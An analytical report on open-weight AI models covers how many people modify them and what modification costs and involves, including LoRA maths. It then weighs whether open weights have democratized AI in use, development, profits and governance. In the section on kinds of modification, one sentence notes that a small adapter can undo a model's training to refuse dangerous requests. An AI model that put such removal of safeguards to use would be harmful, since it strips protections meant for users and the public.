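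### What governments do with open models

Governments also have reasons to want weights. Hugging Face's spring report points out that public agencies can fine-tune open models on local data under their own laws and run them on domestic hardware instead of relying on a foreign cloud company. But many of the best-known public projects make models, which doesn't show that officials use them.

In 2025 South Korea's government chose five organisations, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, to build competitive Korean models. Three Korean models were trending on the Hub at the same time in February 2026. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code. Both efforts could reduce dependence on foreign developers, but likes and downloads on the Hub don't show whether public bodies run the models.

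In 2024, France's digital directorate, DINUM, tested Albert, an assistant it had developed from open-weight models, with staff who help people with official paperwork at public-service counters. The trial counts as some use of open models, but not as using them for most work.

Spending data do not show how much government agencies use open models. Tully and colleagues estimated that the market for specialised government AI products was $350 million in 2025, but they did not separate products that run on open models from those that run on closed ones. An agency that buys such a product may not know which kind of model it uses.

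## Who modifies open models, and what counts as a modification

Open weights give people the technical means to change a model without asking its developer. The Hugging Face Hub lists hundreds of thousands of derivatives. Some behave very differently from their base model, while others are the same model in a different file format. Most have few users or none. Companies also modify models without uploading the results, and at least one of those private models has reached more than a million people.

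### Kinds of modification

The changes below run from those that usually affect a model's behaviour least to those that usually affect it most.

| Change | Usual effect on behaviour | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Format conversion | None intended | A conversion program and enough disk space |
| Quantization | Slightly worse answers, or much worse at very few bits | A ready-made program, sometimes a small sample of text, and a machine that can hold the model |
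| Merging | A mixture of the parent models, hard to predict | Two or more compatible models and enough memory, but no training data |
| Adapter | A new style, task or answer format | Basic programming, from a few dozen to many thousands of examples, and a gaming card for a small model |
| Full fine-tuning | Similar to an adapter, with more room for change | More data and several data-centre processors, even for a fairly small model |
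| Continued pretraining | New general knowledge, such as a language or a technical field | Billions of tokens of text, many processors and specialist staff |

This order holds only in typical cases. A small adapter can undo a model's training to refuse dangerous requests, and full fine-tuning on a few dozen examples may change very little.

The simplest merge takes a weighted average of each pair of matching parameters:

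θ = a × θ₁ + (1 − a) × θ₂

With a = 0.5, a parameter that is 0.2 in one model and 0.6 in the other becomes 0.4. The two models must have the same architecture and should normally come from the same base. Otherwise the parameters in matching positions are unrelated, and the merged model produces nonsense.

Most adapters use a method called LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation. A language model keeps most of its parameters in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix W as it is and trains two much thinner matrices, B and A, whose product the software adds to W:

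W′ = W + B × A

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, LoRA trains 16 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 131,072 numbers, or 0.8% as many. An adapter of this kind for all the main matrices of Llama 3.1 8B takes up about 84 megabytes, compared with 16 gigabytes for the model.

Training only these small matrices also saves memory. Full fine-tuning usually takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the software stores the parameter itself, the direction in which to change it, and several running records of earlier changes. An 8-billion-parameter model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes. With an adapter, the software stores those extra values only for the adapter's parameters. The base model can stay at 4 bits per parameter, which takes 4 to 5 gigabytes, so training can fit on a 12- or 16-gigabyte gaming card if the training texts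 are short.

Small training runs are cheap. Suppose someone has 10,000 examples of 500 tokens each and trains an 8-billion-parameter model on all of them three times, a total of 15 million tokens. Training takes roughly six calculations per parameter per token. If a rented processor performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, the run takes:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10⁶) / (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1,800 seconds

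This half-hour run costs $1.50, assuming the processor rents for $3 an hour. Ten failed attempts would still keep the total under $20, and writing or checking 10,000 good examples would probably cost far more. Continued pretraining of the same model on 10 billion tokens would take the processor about 333 hours and cost about $1,000. Companies that continue pretraining often use much larger models and more text, so their bills can be thousands of times higher.

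### How the Hub counts derivatives

When an uploader names a base model, the Hub tags the upload as a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy. If the uploader doesn't specify the relationship, the Hub guesses it from the files, so a plain duplicate can be counted as a fine-tune in the statistics.

The tags miss many relationships. Someone might train a Qwen model and add "qwen2.5" as a keyword without naming a base, or start from another account's compressed copy of Qwen and name that copy as the base. Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized models and versions prepared for fine-tuning, was the third-largest source of derivatives in Hugging Face's summer 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research. Many of those derivatives are ultimately based on Qwen, but they are attributed to Unsloth when only direct links are counted.

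These differences help explain why published totals for Qwen range from 113,000 to more than 300,000 within one year. The two highest figures for derivatives, in China Daily (2026) and Fortune (2026), appear to come from Alibaba. *hf derivatives monthly*, a small dataset on the Hub, includes a count for June.

| Date in 2026 | Qwen derivatives | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| January | More than 180,000 | China Daily |
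| March | More than 113,000, or over 200,000 with every model tagged Qwen | Hugging Face |
| June | 134,553 | *hf derivatives monthly* |
| August | 151,448 | Hugging Face, quoted by Constellation Research |
| August | More than 300,000 | Alibaba, quoted by Fortune |
| November | More than 170,000 | Hugging Face, reported by ifeng |

The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* points out that Alibaba's August figure is about twice what Hugging Face counted on its own site. Alibaba may have included models on ModelScope, which it runs, but neither report explains how the company calculated its total.

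Even Hugging Face's own figures are not fully consistent. Its totals grew by at least 250 derivatives a day from March to August, but the summer report gives a rate of 180 to 210 a day for the first seven months of the year. The March figure may have been based on older data, or Hugging Face may have changed its definition. The totals are reliable enough to show that Qwen is the most modified family of language models, but not to measure how quickly modification is growing.

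Lambert and Brand use a much stricter count. They include only derivatives of the roughly 1,500 language models they track, require more than five lifetime downloads, and leave out copies in GGUF and MLX, two formats for running models locally. By this measure, Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and fell to 11%. The download minimum doesn't exclude all spam, and Lambert and Brand attribute an odd result for June 2024 mostly to it.

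Chinese models were the base for 70% of new derivatives in February 2026. Nearly all of these were built on Alibaba's models, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and every other Chinese developer together accounted for only about 1% of new derivatives. DeepSeek's models were among the most used on gateways at the time, so heavy use does not necessarily lead to much public modification. The likely reason is size, since training DeepSeek's largest models takes a group of servers.

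### Family trees

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) followed the tags from model to model to build family trees, covering all 1.86 million models then on the Hub.

One example is a family tree of 147 models that starts with IBM's Granite 3.1. The original has 18 direct derivatives, of which five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantized copies. The other 128 models descend from two of the five fine-tunes, over five generations. Quantized copies and adapters are generally much less likely than fine-tunes to have derivatives, since people normally use them as they are.

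Most model family trees are wide and shallow, with many people modifying the same original. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from the German company Black Forest Labs, had more direct derivatives than any other model, mostly adapters for particular styles or subjects. A few trees are nearly 40 generations deep. Some of these long chains may come from one account that kept training and uploading the same model, since it seems unlikely that 40 different people each improved on the previous person's work.

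Laufer and colleagues also compared models' descriptions on the Hub, such as their licence, language and task. Two fine-tunes of the same base resembled each other more closely than either resembled the base. The researchers take this as evidence that developers push models in similar directions. But people who use the same training program often get the same automatically written description, so the comparison provides little evidence about how much the models' weights or answers changed.

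A change in declared task is more informative, because adapting a model to a different task, such as turning a general language model into a classifier, usually requires training. The declared tasks differed in 23% of the links between a base model and its derivative, although some of these differences may be labelling errors.

The licence changed in about 48,000 (15%) of 320,065 links between a model and its derivative. Most changes were from restrictive licences, such as those for Gemma and Llama, to licences with fewer conditions. Google's Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement, and it prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. Gemma derivatives with a different licence most often use Apache 2.0 or MIT, which contain neither rule.

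Laufer and colleagues suggest that the pressure to be open is stronger than the fear of legal consequences. Carelessness could produce the same pattern, because someone who uploads a weekend project may pick a familiar licence without reading the original. Either way, anyone who relies on the label may believe they have more rights than the developer granted.

Derivatives also come with less documentation. On average, a base model's description is about twice as long as its derivative's, and about 30% of derivatives have a description that includes the words "automatically generated" or "generated automatically". Many also list fewer languages than the base, usually keeping English. A shorter list doesn't always mean that the model handles fewer languages, since an uploader who tested only English may list only English.

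All these results depend on uploaders naming a base model. The researchers also treat different sizes of the same model as unrelated if the developer published each as an original, so the true families are larger than the trees show.

### How many derivatives change behaviour and have users

*hf derivatives monthly* breaks down derivatives by type for the 20 developers whose models have the most. Of the 134,553 derivatives of Qwen's models, about 70% were adapters, 21% fine-tunes and 7% quantized copies. Black Forest Labs' models had 38,823 derivatives, 97% of them adapters. Nearly all of the 5,162 derivatives of models from LeRobot, Hugging Face's robotics project, were fine-tunes, probably because people have to train a control model for their own robot and task.

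The 20 developers' models had 423,899 derivatives in total. Adapters and fine-tunes, which normally change a model's behaviour, made up 92.5% of them, and the rest were quantized copies and a small "other" category. The Hub-wide download rates from Hugging Face's summer report, as Wallstreetcn gives them, allow a rough estimate of how many of the adapters and fine-tunes people use.

| Step | Share kept | Models left |
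|---|---|---|
| All derivatives of the 20 developers | 100% | 423,899 |
| Adapters and fine-tunes | 92.5% | 392,286 |
| At least 200 lifetime downloads | 14.4% | About 56,000 |
| In the most downloaded 1.5% | 1.5% of adapters and fine-tunes | About 5,900 |

The last two steps assume that derivatives are as popular as other models. Derivatives are probably less popular than originals from well-known companies, which would make both estimates too high. But the dataset covers only 20 developers and leaves out Unsloth, which Hugging Face ranks third, and this would make the estimates too low. The dataset also lists no merges, even though the Hub has many, so it must have missed them or put them in another category.

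Two hundred downloads is also a low threshold, since a single automated program can reach it within a year. Derivative totals are cumulative, so they include models that people trained in 2024 and abandoned within a week.

Software may have created some of the uploads. Gensyn, a company whose network trains small models on many participants' computers, had 3,183 derivatives from only five base models. Participants' machines probably uploaded many of these automatically. In September 2026, programs that identified themselves as AI agents created about one in seven new repositories on the Hub, according to ifeng. These repositories include datasets and applications as well as models, and a person may have asked for many of them. Still, the number of uploads is becoming a less reliable guide to the number of people.

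### Which derivatives people download

Quantized copies make up a small share of derivatives but receive many downloads. Among the 2,875 popular models that Longpre and colleagues studied in detail, quantized models received 12.2% of downloads in 2025, up from 1.1% in 2023. Models trained with parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA received 8.8%, and merges received 1.3%, down from 3.8% in 2023.

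Combining these figures with the June dataset suggests that a quantized copy gets about 12 times as many downloads as an adapter. The two sources cover different models and dates, so the ratio could be far off. A large difference still makes sense, because thousands of people may want the same compressed copy of Qwen, while an adapter that imitates one illustrator's style may interest only its maker.

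The accounts that supply these copies have become very popular. In the year to August 2025, lmstudio-community, which publishes models in formats for the LM Studio desktop program, had 16.4% of downloads of models created that year, more than the 15.8% for all American developers combined. Longpre and colleagues put the account in their "international or online" group, where it made up more than two thirds of downloads. LM Studio is an American company, and assigning the account to the United States would have roughly doubled the American share.

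Another repackager, comfy, had 5.4%. It prepares files for ComfyUI, a program for generating images and video. The mlx-community account, which converts models for Apple computers, had 2.6%. At least five of the ten most downloaded new models that year were converted or repackaged copies, including small versions of Llama and Qwen made to run in a web browser.

Repackagers rarely try to change how a model behaves, but they considerably influence what people run. Someone who opens LM Studio and picks a suggested model gets the version and compression level that a repackager chose. Longpre and colleagues describe repackagers' accounts as a new layer between developers and users. If a repackager stopped supporting a model, beginners could find it much harder to run, even though the original weights would still be available.

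More recent figures suggest that the share of downloads going to copies varies a lot between developers. The Stochastic Parrot's *Open Weights, Counted* (2026) matched the language models it tracked to their original developers. It found that copies on other people's accounts received 38% of Qwen's downloads in September 2026, 70% of Mistral's and 8% of OpenAI's. The site publishes articles written by AI, so these figures need independent confirmation. But the low figure for OpenAI is plausible, because the company released its gpt-oss models already compressed to about 4 bits, which left repackagers with less to do.

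Some individuals who modify models have large audiences. The account alvdansen, which publishes style adapters for image generators, accounted for 3.1% of downloads of new models in the year to August 2025, compared with 4.6% for Alibaba's Qwen account. One person's modifications can probably become popular most easily in image generation, because users can judge a style at a glance and attach the adapter to a model they already have.

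### What the 39% figure means

Hugging Face states in its spring report that independent or unaffiliated developers rose from 17% to 39% of all downloads, while industry fell from around 70% to 37%. These figures are shares of downloads, but the 39% is often misread to mean that 39% of the people who use open models are hobbyists.

The 39% is the share of downloads that went to models uploaded by people without a listed organisation. A bank's download of a hobbyist's compressed copy of Llama counts towards the 39%, while a hobbyist's download of Qwen from Alibaba's page counts towards industry. The figure therefore doesn't show whether the downloaders were hobbyists, companies or automated systems.

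Unaffiliated users' share of downloads also doesn't measure how many independent people develop models. Over the full five years, two individual accounts, Bingsu and lllyasviel, had 10% of all downloads, or about a quarter of the downloads of unaffiliated users' models. Bingsu's two most popular repositories are adetailer, a set of small models that find faces and hands in generated images so that software can redraw them, and an unmodified copy of an object-detection model. An add-on for a popular image program downloads the adetailer files automatically, so many of the people who downloaded them probably never chose to.

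Hugging Face also reports that individual users were the fourth most popular source of new trending models in 2025, when counted as one group and compared with single organisations such as Alibaba. This is evidence that people outside companies can attract attention on the Hub, but a group of millions would probably rank highly even if very few of its members succeeded.

### Modification outside the Hub

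A company that modifies an open model for its own product has little reason to upload the result. The clearest example is Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 but isn't included in the public count of Kimi derivatives. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the computing. If that is right, Cursor's own training used about three times as much computing as the base model, and far more than the training of almost any derivative on the Hub.

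Other companies seem to be taking the same approach. According to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, many American start-ups are trying to fine-tune large Chinese models. These start-ups may prefer not to name the base model, because customers could object to a Chinese model or wonder what they are paying for.

Specialist services let companies without their own processors train open models further. With Tinker, from the American company Thinking Machines, customers supply the data and write the training instructions, and Tinker's servers do the computing. Customers need good data and an understanding of training, but they don't have to manage servers. According to Hugging Face, all the models Tinker offered as of March 2026 were open-weight. Menlo Ventures' 2026 survey suggests that it is now normal for businesses that train existing models further to rely on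 an outside partner.

Private modification may account for more use than all public derivatives combined. Fireworks reports 40 trillion tokens a day, all for models customised for its clients. "Customised" could mean anything from adding a small adapter to months of training, but even a tenth of that figure would be a large amount of use that is not included in counts of derivatives on the Hub.

In the first seven months of 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters were fine-tuned, quantized, converted or adapted from Chinese models, according to Wallstreetcn's account of Hugging Face's summer report.

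That description is misleading because much of the work was repackaging. The chipmakers NVIDIA and AMD added the most new model repositories in 2026, more than 200 each, and Hugging Face found that many of these models were versions prepared for the chipmakers' own hardware. A chipmaker that publishes a fast version of Kimi is advertising its processors, not claiming to have built a rival model. American companies also released some original models of this size, including NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra (561 billion parameters) and Thinking Machines' Inkling (952 billion). The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that American companies often start from Chinese weights when they want a very large open model.

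### How many people and companies modify models

No source counts the people behind the derivatives, but the number who publish behaviour-changing models can be roughly estimated as:

N = M / k

There are about 392,000 adapters and fine-tunes for the 20 developers in the June dataset. Many people upload a single experiment, while some accounts upload hundreds. If each person or group uploads between 3 and 20 on average, then between about 20,000 and 130,000 people or groups uploaded them. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of Hugging Face's 18 million users.

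Fewer people make something that others use. About 56,000 adapters and fine-tunes have at least 200 downloads. If each person or group made 3 to 10 of them, about 6,000 to 19,000 people or groups made them all. This is the best available estimate for substantial public modification, meaning training that changes how a model behaves and produces something with at least a small audience. It could easily be wrong by a factor of three or more, because the number made per person or group is a guess and the download rate comes from the Hub as a whole.

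Continued pretraining is rarer still. Miller and colleagues found it far less often than fine-tuning in the research papers they examined. Its cost and the expertise it requires probably limit it to well-funded research groups and companies, perhaps hundreds or a few thousand worldwide.

The number of companies that modify models privately is even less certain. Converting Menlo Ventures' figure of 10% of AI developers into a number of companies would require knowing how many developers the survey represents and how many work at the same company. The Fireworks figure of 40 trillion tokens a day could come from 40 companies using a trillion tokens each or from 40,000 using a billion each.

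## Whether open weights have democratized AI

Supporters often claim that open-weight models democratize AI. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued in an open letter that open release would give more people access to AI's benefits and keep power from concentrating in a few companies. Hugging Face says in its spring 2026 report that creating competitive models is "more accessible than ever before" for individuals.

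Mozilla emphasises ownership. Its September 2026 report opens with a Māori broadcaster that builds speech models, East African farmers who diagnose crop disease offline, and a Swiss consortium that trained a national model. "They own it, and that is the whole idea," writes Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer.

Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla all have an interest in claiming that open weights have democratized AI. Meta wanted developers to build on Llama, Hugging Face hosts open models, and Mozilla campaigns for them. The claim could still be true, depending on what "democratize" means.

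### Four meanings of democratization

Researchers are often vague about what they mean by "democratization." *Understanding "Democratization" in NLP and ML Research*, a 2024 review of how papers on language technology and machine learning use the word, found that 75% of the papers did not state a goal. Those that did mostly meant wider access and use.

Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings:

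- **Use:** more people can use AI.
- **Development:** more people can help to design and build it.
- **Profits:** the money that AI generates is spread more widely.
- **Governance:** the people whom AI affects have a say in how others use, develop and share it.

These goals can conflict. If voters decide to restrict a dangerous tool, they take part in governing it but lose access to it. Seger and colleagues give governance priority, because wider access is only desirable if the people it affects want it. They suggest that people who only mean making AI available to everyone use the term "broad accessibility" instead. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that AI can't be effectively democratized without democratic governance.

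### The argument in four premises

Supporters rarely set out the whole argument, but it seems to need four premises:

1. Anyone may download an open-weight model.
2. People who may download a model can run or change it.
3. People who can do this actually do it.
4. When they do, power over AI shifts towards them.

The second and third premises work like filters. If 1,000 people are allowed to download a model, 40% of them have a suitable device, and 45% of those use it, the model has 180 users. The fourth premise could fail even if all 1,000 used it, because using a model doesn't necessarily give people any control over it.

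The first premise is nearly true in practice. Longpre and colleagues found that, among the most popular models, those that require people to accept conditions or share their details accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. The legal position is less clear, because 31% of downloads were of models with no documented licence, which leaves users without clear permission. About 55% were of models whose licences broadly allow open use. Governments could also withdraw access. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it.

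### Wider use

Very few AI users run open weights themselves. About 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026, according to Microsoft figures reported by IT-Online. If about 5.3 billion people are of working age, that is roughly 940 million users. The estimated 2 to 18 million people who knowingly run a language model on their own computer would be 0.2% to 2% of them.

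Hosted services and apps reach far more people. Microsoft's researchers credit DeepSeek's free, open models with increasing AI use across the developing world, according to ClickOrlando's *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says* (2026). They estimate DeepSeek's market share at 11% to 14% in Ethiopia, Uganda and several other African countries, according to AM 590 The Answer's copy of the same story. DeepSeek was common in many places where phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei had it as the default chatbot.

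These people are using a free app, and most have probably never heard of model weights. Open release may still have helped them indirectly, since it lets other companies host DeepSeek's models and build them into products. But a free, closed chatbot preinstalled on phones might have spread just as quickly.

Language is another barrier, because a free model is of little use to someone whose language it handles badly. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* finds that, even after adjusting for income and internet access, AI use is lower in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text.

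Mozilla's crop example matches PlantVillage Nuru, a free phone app that can diagnose diseases of cassava, a staple root crop, offline. Penn State University developed it with several agricultural organisations. *Accuracy of a Smartphone-Based Object Detection Model, PlantVillage Nuru* (Mrisho, Mbilinyi and colleagues, 2020) compared the app with agricultural advisers and farmers in East Africa. Nuru identified symptoms correctly 65% of the time, the advisers 40% to 58%, and the farmers 18% to 31%. In the field, checking six leaves on each plant raised the app's accuracy to between 74% and 88%.

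Good accuracy did not lead to lasting use. Adjéi, Traoré and colleagues surveyed 146 registered users of the PlantVillage Nuru app in Côte d'Ivoire in August 2023, about two years after a project to introduce it had ended (*Perception and adoption by cassava farmers of the PlantVillage Nuru application*, 2024). Only 45% still used the app. In one district, recorded uses fell from 47 in one half-year to 5 in the next.

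Only 40% of the farmers owned a smartphone, and 65% named the lack of one as an obstacle. Another obstacle was the app's complexity, named by 41%. One farmer said people used the app less after the advisers left and the payments to cover costs stopped. Falling use doesn't always mean the app failed, since another farmer needed it less after learning to recognise the disease without it.

Nuru is also weak evidence that open weights in particular have democratized AI. According to CGIAR's *Nuru mobile phone app is being scaled out to help farmers* (2020), its developers trained a model on 2,756 images of cassava leaves using TensorFlow, Google's free machine-learning software. Farmers received a finished app that they could use offline, but calling this "ownership" exaggerates their control over it.

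Open weights have led more people to use AI, mainly by making hosted services and apps cheaper. Most of these new users have no more control over the model than users of a closed one, and the benefits are smallest for people who have no smartphone or whose language AI models support poorly.

### Wider development

Mozilla's Māori example comes closer to what supporters mean by ownership. Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, has built speech tools for te reo Māori, the Māori language. In *Text-to-speech on Edge Devices for te reo Māori and ‘Ōlelo Hawaiʻi*, Keith, Leoni and colleagues (2024) describe synthetic voices they made with two people in mind: a woman who cannot speak and wants to communicate in Māori, and a legally blind man who works on reviving Hawaiian.

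They had only a few hours of suitable recordings, so they first trained a model on about 99 hours of Spanish, which shares many sounds with Māori, then trained it further on 5.5 hours of a male Māori speaker and 2.4 hours of a female one. The model has about 7 million parameters and takes up 20 megabytes. It ran offline on a communication device and took about half a second to produce each second of speech.

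The team trained its own Spanish model using Piper, a free program for training voices, and public-domain Spanish recordings. The project therefore depended on open software and data rather than on weights that a large company had published.

Building the Māori voices also depended on money and equipment. They were trained on a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. In 2019 New Zealand's government awarded Te Hiku $13 million for a seven-year language technology project, according to the Northern Advocate. *Maori text to speech model spurns big tech's values* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article, reports that a Wellington company donated a year of hosting and computing for another Māori voice model.

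There is little public evidence of how many people use Te Hiku's tools. Lee reports in *Māori Speech AI Model Helps Preserve and Promote New Zealand Indigenous Language* that about 20 Māori radio stations use Te Hiku's content platform, but a station can use the platform without using the speech models. Te Hiku's dictation app had one rating on the App Store. Few people speak Māori, though, so a tool can matter a great deal to them without having many users.

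Open weights play a more direct part in work on African languages. *The African Languages Lab* (2025) tested a Llama model with about 1 billion parameters on translation in 31 languages. The model averaged 2.27 out of 100 on BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, so it was almost useless in most of the languages. Fine-tuning improved it greatly, although Google's translations were still much better in Kinyarwanda.

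*AfriScience-MT* (2026) found that a fine-tuned open translation model with 1.3 billion parameters came within one point of GPT-5.4 on scientific texts in 8 of 12 language directions, as measured by COMET, an automatic quality score. The model runs on one mid-range graphics processor, so an African university could host, check and retrain it cheaply.

The developers of such models don't always come from the communities that speak the language. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues at the French telecom company Orange adapted models to Wolof, which 23 million people speak, mostly in Senegal. They published the models, but the only use they report is in Orange's internal customer-care trials.

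Models can also fail on everyday speech. *Towards Model as a Library* (2026) cites tests of models adapted to the formal West African Pidgin of BBC broadcasts. They scored 76 to 83 on a measure of text similarity, but only about 54 on everyday Pidgin. *DONDO* (2026), which presents a set of open speech-recognition models for African languages, warns of a similar problem because much of the training audio consists of people reading religious texts. It estimates that these languages have about 114 million first-language speakers, which indicates the models' potential reach rather than their use.

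Mozilla's survey shows which difficulties people who already work as developers have with open models. The table gives the share of them in each region who reported each one.

| Region | Computing costs | Privacy, security or compliance | Deployment or scaling | Lack of specialised support | Fine-tuning or customising | No major difficulties | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and Israel | 25% | 20% | 27% | 17% | 22% | 9% | 286 |
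| North America | 26% | 27% | 24% | 16% | 18% | 21% | 277 |
| Greater China | 29% | 18% | 19% | 21% | 18% | 16% | 206 |
| South Asia | 28% | 39% | 24% | 31% | 20% | 5% | 192 |
| Rest of East Asia | 28% | 29% | 11% | 24% | 11% | 14% | 164 |
| South America | 28% | 28% | 30% | 23% | 22% | 4% | 147 |
| Eastern Europe and former Soviet states | 29% | 25% | 26% | 23% | 18% | 8% | 98 |
| Oceania | 18% | 22% | 25% | 32% | 12% | 12% | 39 |

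The last two samples are too small to be reliable. In the other regions, computing costs trouble similar shares of developers, but access to expertise, which doesn't come with a downloaded model, varies. In South Asia, 31% lack specialised support, nearly twice the share in North America.

The table has no row for Africa, and the regions it lists account for almost all respondents, so the survey probably included few people from Africa. It also leaves out people who couldn't afford to develop AI at all, which may be why costs look so similar across regions. The survey is therefore weak evidence about the people democratization is supposed to help most.

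The claim that open weights have democratized AI is strongest for development. Tens of thousands of people or groups have probably published models they trained further, and small teams have made tools for languages that had few or none. But most of these developers are adapting a model that a large company designed, and they often know very little about how it was made.

### What missing training data prevents

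Developers of the most popular open models have become much less likely to share their training data. Longpre and colleagues measured this by share of downloads among the 2,875 popular models they studied in detail.

| Period | Downloads of models with available training data | Downloads of models with undisclosed training data |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 or earlier | 79.3% | 9.8% |
| 2023 | 58.5% | 23.4% |
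| 2024 | 53.5% | 31.6% |
| 2025 | 39.8% | 43.1% |

Part of the fall reflects a change in what people download. Text encoders such as BERT fell from about 77% of downloads to 33% over the same period, while text generators became more popular. Someone who picks a popular model today is much less likely to be able to see its training data, but developers did not necessarily withdraw data they had already published.

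People with only the weights can run a model, fine-tune it and study its internal calculations. Without the training data, they can't reliably check whether the developer trained it on the questions in a test, which would make its score on that test unreliable. A language community can't find out whether its recordings were included. They also can't retrain the model with one decision changed, such as leaving out a disputed source, to see what difference it made.

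The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) warns that when developers withhold data and code, their decisions become the defaults for everyone who builds on the model. Fine-tuning can change some of these defaults, but people first have to notice them.

Publishing the data would not let most people rebuild a large model, because they would still lack the computing power. Universities, auditors and public consortia would gain the most. The Swiss consortium released its data and training code too, so other institutions with enough computing power could check or repeat its work, an option few users of the most popular models have.

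### Who gains from open models

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West make the best-known case against the democratization claim in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They accept that openness can make AI more transparent and easier to reuse and extend. But a large AI system also needs data, human labour, software frameworks and a great deal of computing power, and publishing weights provides none of these.

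These resources are "pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies", according to an earlier version of the argument quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2023). Openness may strengthen those companies, because they can absorb outsiders' improvements into their own products and they control the cloud services and other channels that reach customers.

Recent events support much of this. A start-up that downloads Kimi for free still has to buy or rent processors, often NVIDIA's, to run it. NVIDIA has agreed to buy Hugging Face, and Stripe has agreed to buy OpenRouter. Even Te Hiku used NVIDIA's free toolkit and processors for its speech recognition, and NVIDIA published an article about the project.

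Open models earn little for their developers. Mozilla's July 2026 announcement states that they handle roughly a third of AI use but capture only 4% of revenue. This looks like a failure to share profits, but low prices also leave money with customers. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies send about 2,900 trillion tokens a month to open models, at an average of $0.13 per million tokens, compared with $0.70 for closed models. Sending all those tokens to closed models at that price would have cost them an additional:

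2,900 × 10⁶ × ($0.70 − $0.13) ≈ $1.65 billion a month

This is the most they could have saved, because they would not have bought all that work at the higher price and the models differ in quality. Most of the savings go to businesses that already spend a lot on AI. Their customers gain only if competition lowers prices or the businesses offer better products.

Supporters also say open weights give companies bargaining power, because a company that can switch to DeepSeek is in a better position to negotiate with OpenAI. OpenAI cut its prices heavily in autumn 2026, though competition from other closed developers could also explain those cuts. Open weights also offer some protection against price increases by open developers. When DeepSeek raised its prices for generated text by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6 in August, other companies could still host its published models for less.

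Independent research is a stronger reply. Miller and colleagues found 242 papers in which scientists had done work that needed the weights, and anyone can benefit from the results without running a model. A farmer whose adviser checks a cassava field with Nuru also benefits this way, as does a shopper who finds a product through an open search model. Seger and colleagues similarly argue that a few specialists could use a restricted AI tool to develop medicines for everyone.

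These replies show that open weights bring benefits, but don't refute Widder, Whittaker and West, whose main concern is who controls the industry. Cheap tokens can make a company's customers better off while the same firms still control the processors and cloud services. Open weights have spread savings and knowledge fairly widely, but there is much less evidence that they have spread profits.

### Who gets a say

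Publishing a model can take a decision away from the people it affects. In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, an open speech-recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the web. *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns languages* (Chandran, 2023) reports that the audio included 1,381 hours of te reo Māori.

OpenAI's Whisper made speech recognition available to anyone who could run it, but Māori speakers had no collective say in whether it should exist. Members of Te Hiku's language project objected to the model in *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (2023). In a passage that Willison (2023) quotes, they ask where the developers of such models got indigenous data and who gave them the right to build on it and release the result.

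Te Hiku lets contributors keep ownership of their recordings, and its licence forbids using its tools for purposes such as discrimination, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. The licence is named after kaitiakitanga, the Māori principle of guardianship. A system with such limits is not open source by the Open Source Initiative's definition. Te Hiku, one of Mozilla's leading examples of open AI, therefore gives a community more control partly by restricting what outsiders can do.

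The economist Albert Hirschman distinguished between "exit", leaving an organisation that performs badly, and "voice", trying to change it from within. Ordinary open weights offer a valuable form of exit, because someone who has downloaded a model can refuse an update, move to another host or keep using an old version. They don't give that person a voice in what Alibaba trains next or whether it publishes the weights.

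Governments are also looking for ways to stop relying on foreign suppliers. Mozilla counts 47 countries that restrict foreign processing for critical work. On June 3, 2026, the European Commission published an open-source strategy as part of a package on technological sovereignty (Muto, 2026, *The EU Open Source Policy*). A government that runs a model on its own servers doesn't have to worry about a foreign company cutting off its access. But this gives power to the state, and citizens gain a say only if they can influence how the state uses it.

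Many of these governments and companies would be replacing American suppliers with Chinese ones. Chinese models already lead other open models in downloads, gateway traffic and new derivatives. In Lambert and Brand's download data, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for China, the United States and Europe is about 0.45, close to the 0.5 that two equal suppliers would produce.

Relying on published weights is safer than relying on a foreign service, because nobody can recall a downloaded copy. American companies can also run Chinese models on American servers. But models go out of date quickly. Hugging Face reports that interest in a new open model lasts about six weeks on average, so most users also depend on regular new releases. If Alibaba stopped publishing Qwen, users would keep the models they had downloaded, but many would soon need another supplier.

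Microsoft researchers describe open-source AI as a possible "geopolitical instrument" for extending Chinese influence. Microsoft competes with Chinese AI companies, but the concern doesn't depend on its motives. Developers decide which languages a model handles well and which subjects it avoids, and people who build on the model inherit those decisions unless they change them.

The rise of Chinese models has spread power from the companies of one country to those of two, and competition between them gives users more choice, but it has not given the public much influence over either group. Seger and colleagues consider governance the most important meaning of AI democratization. On governance, open weights have made it easier to leave a supplier but have given most people almost no say in which models companies build or release.

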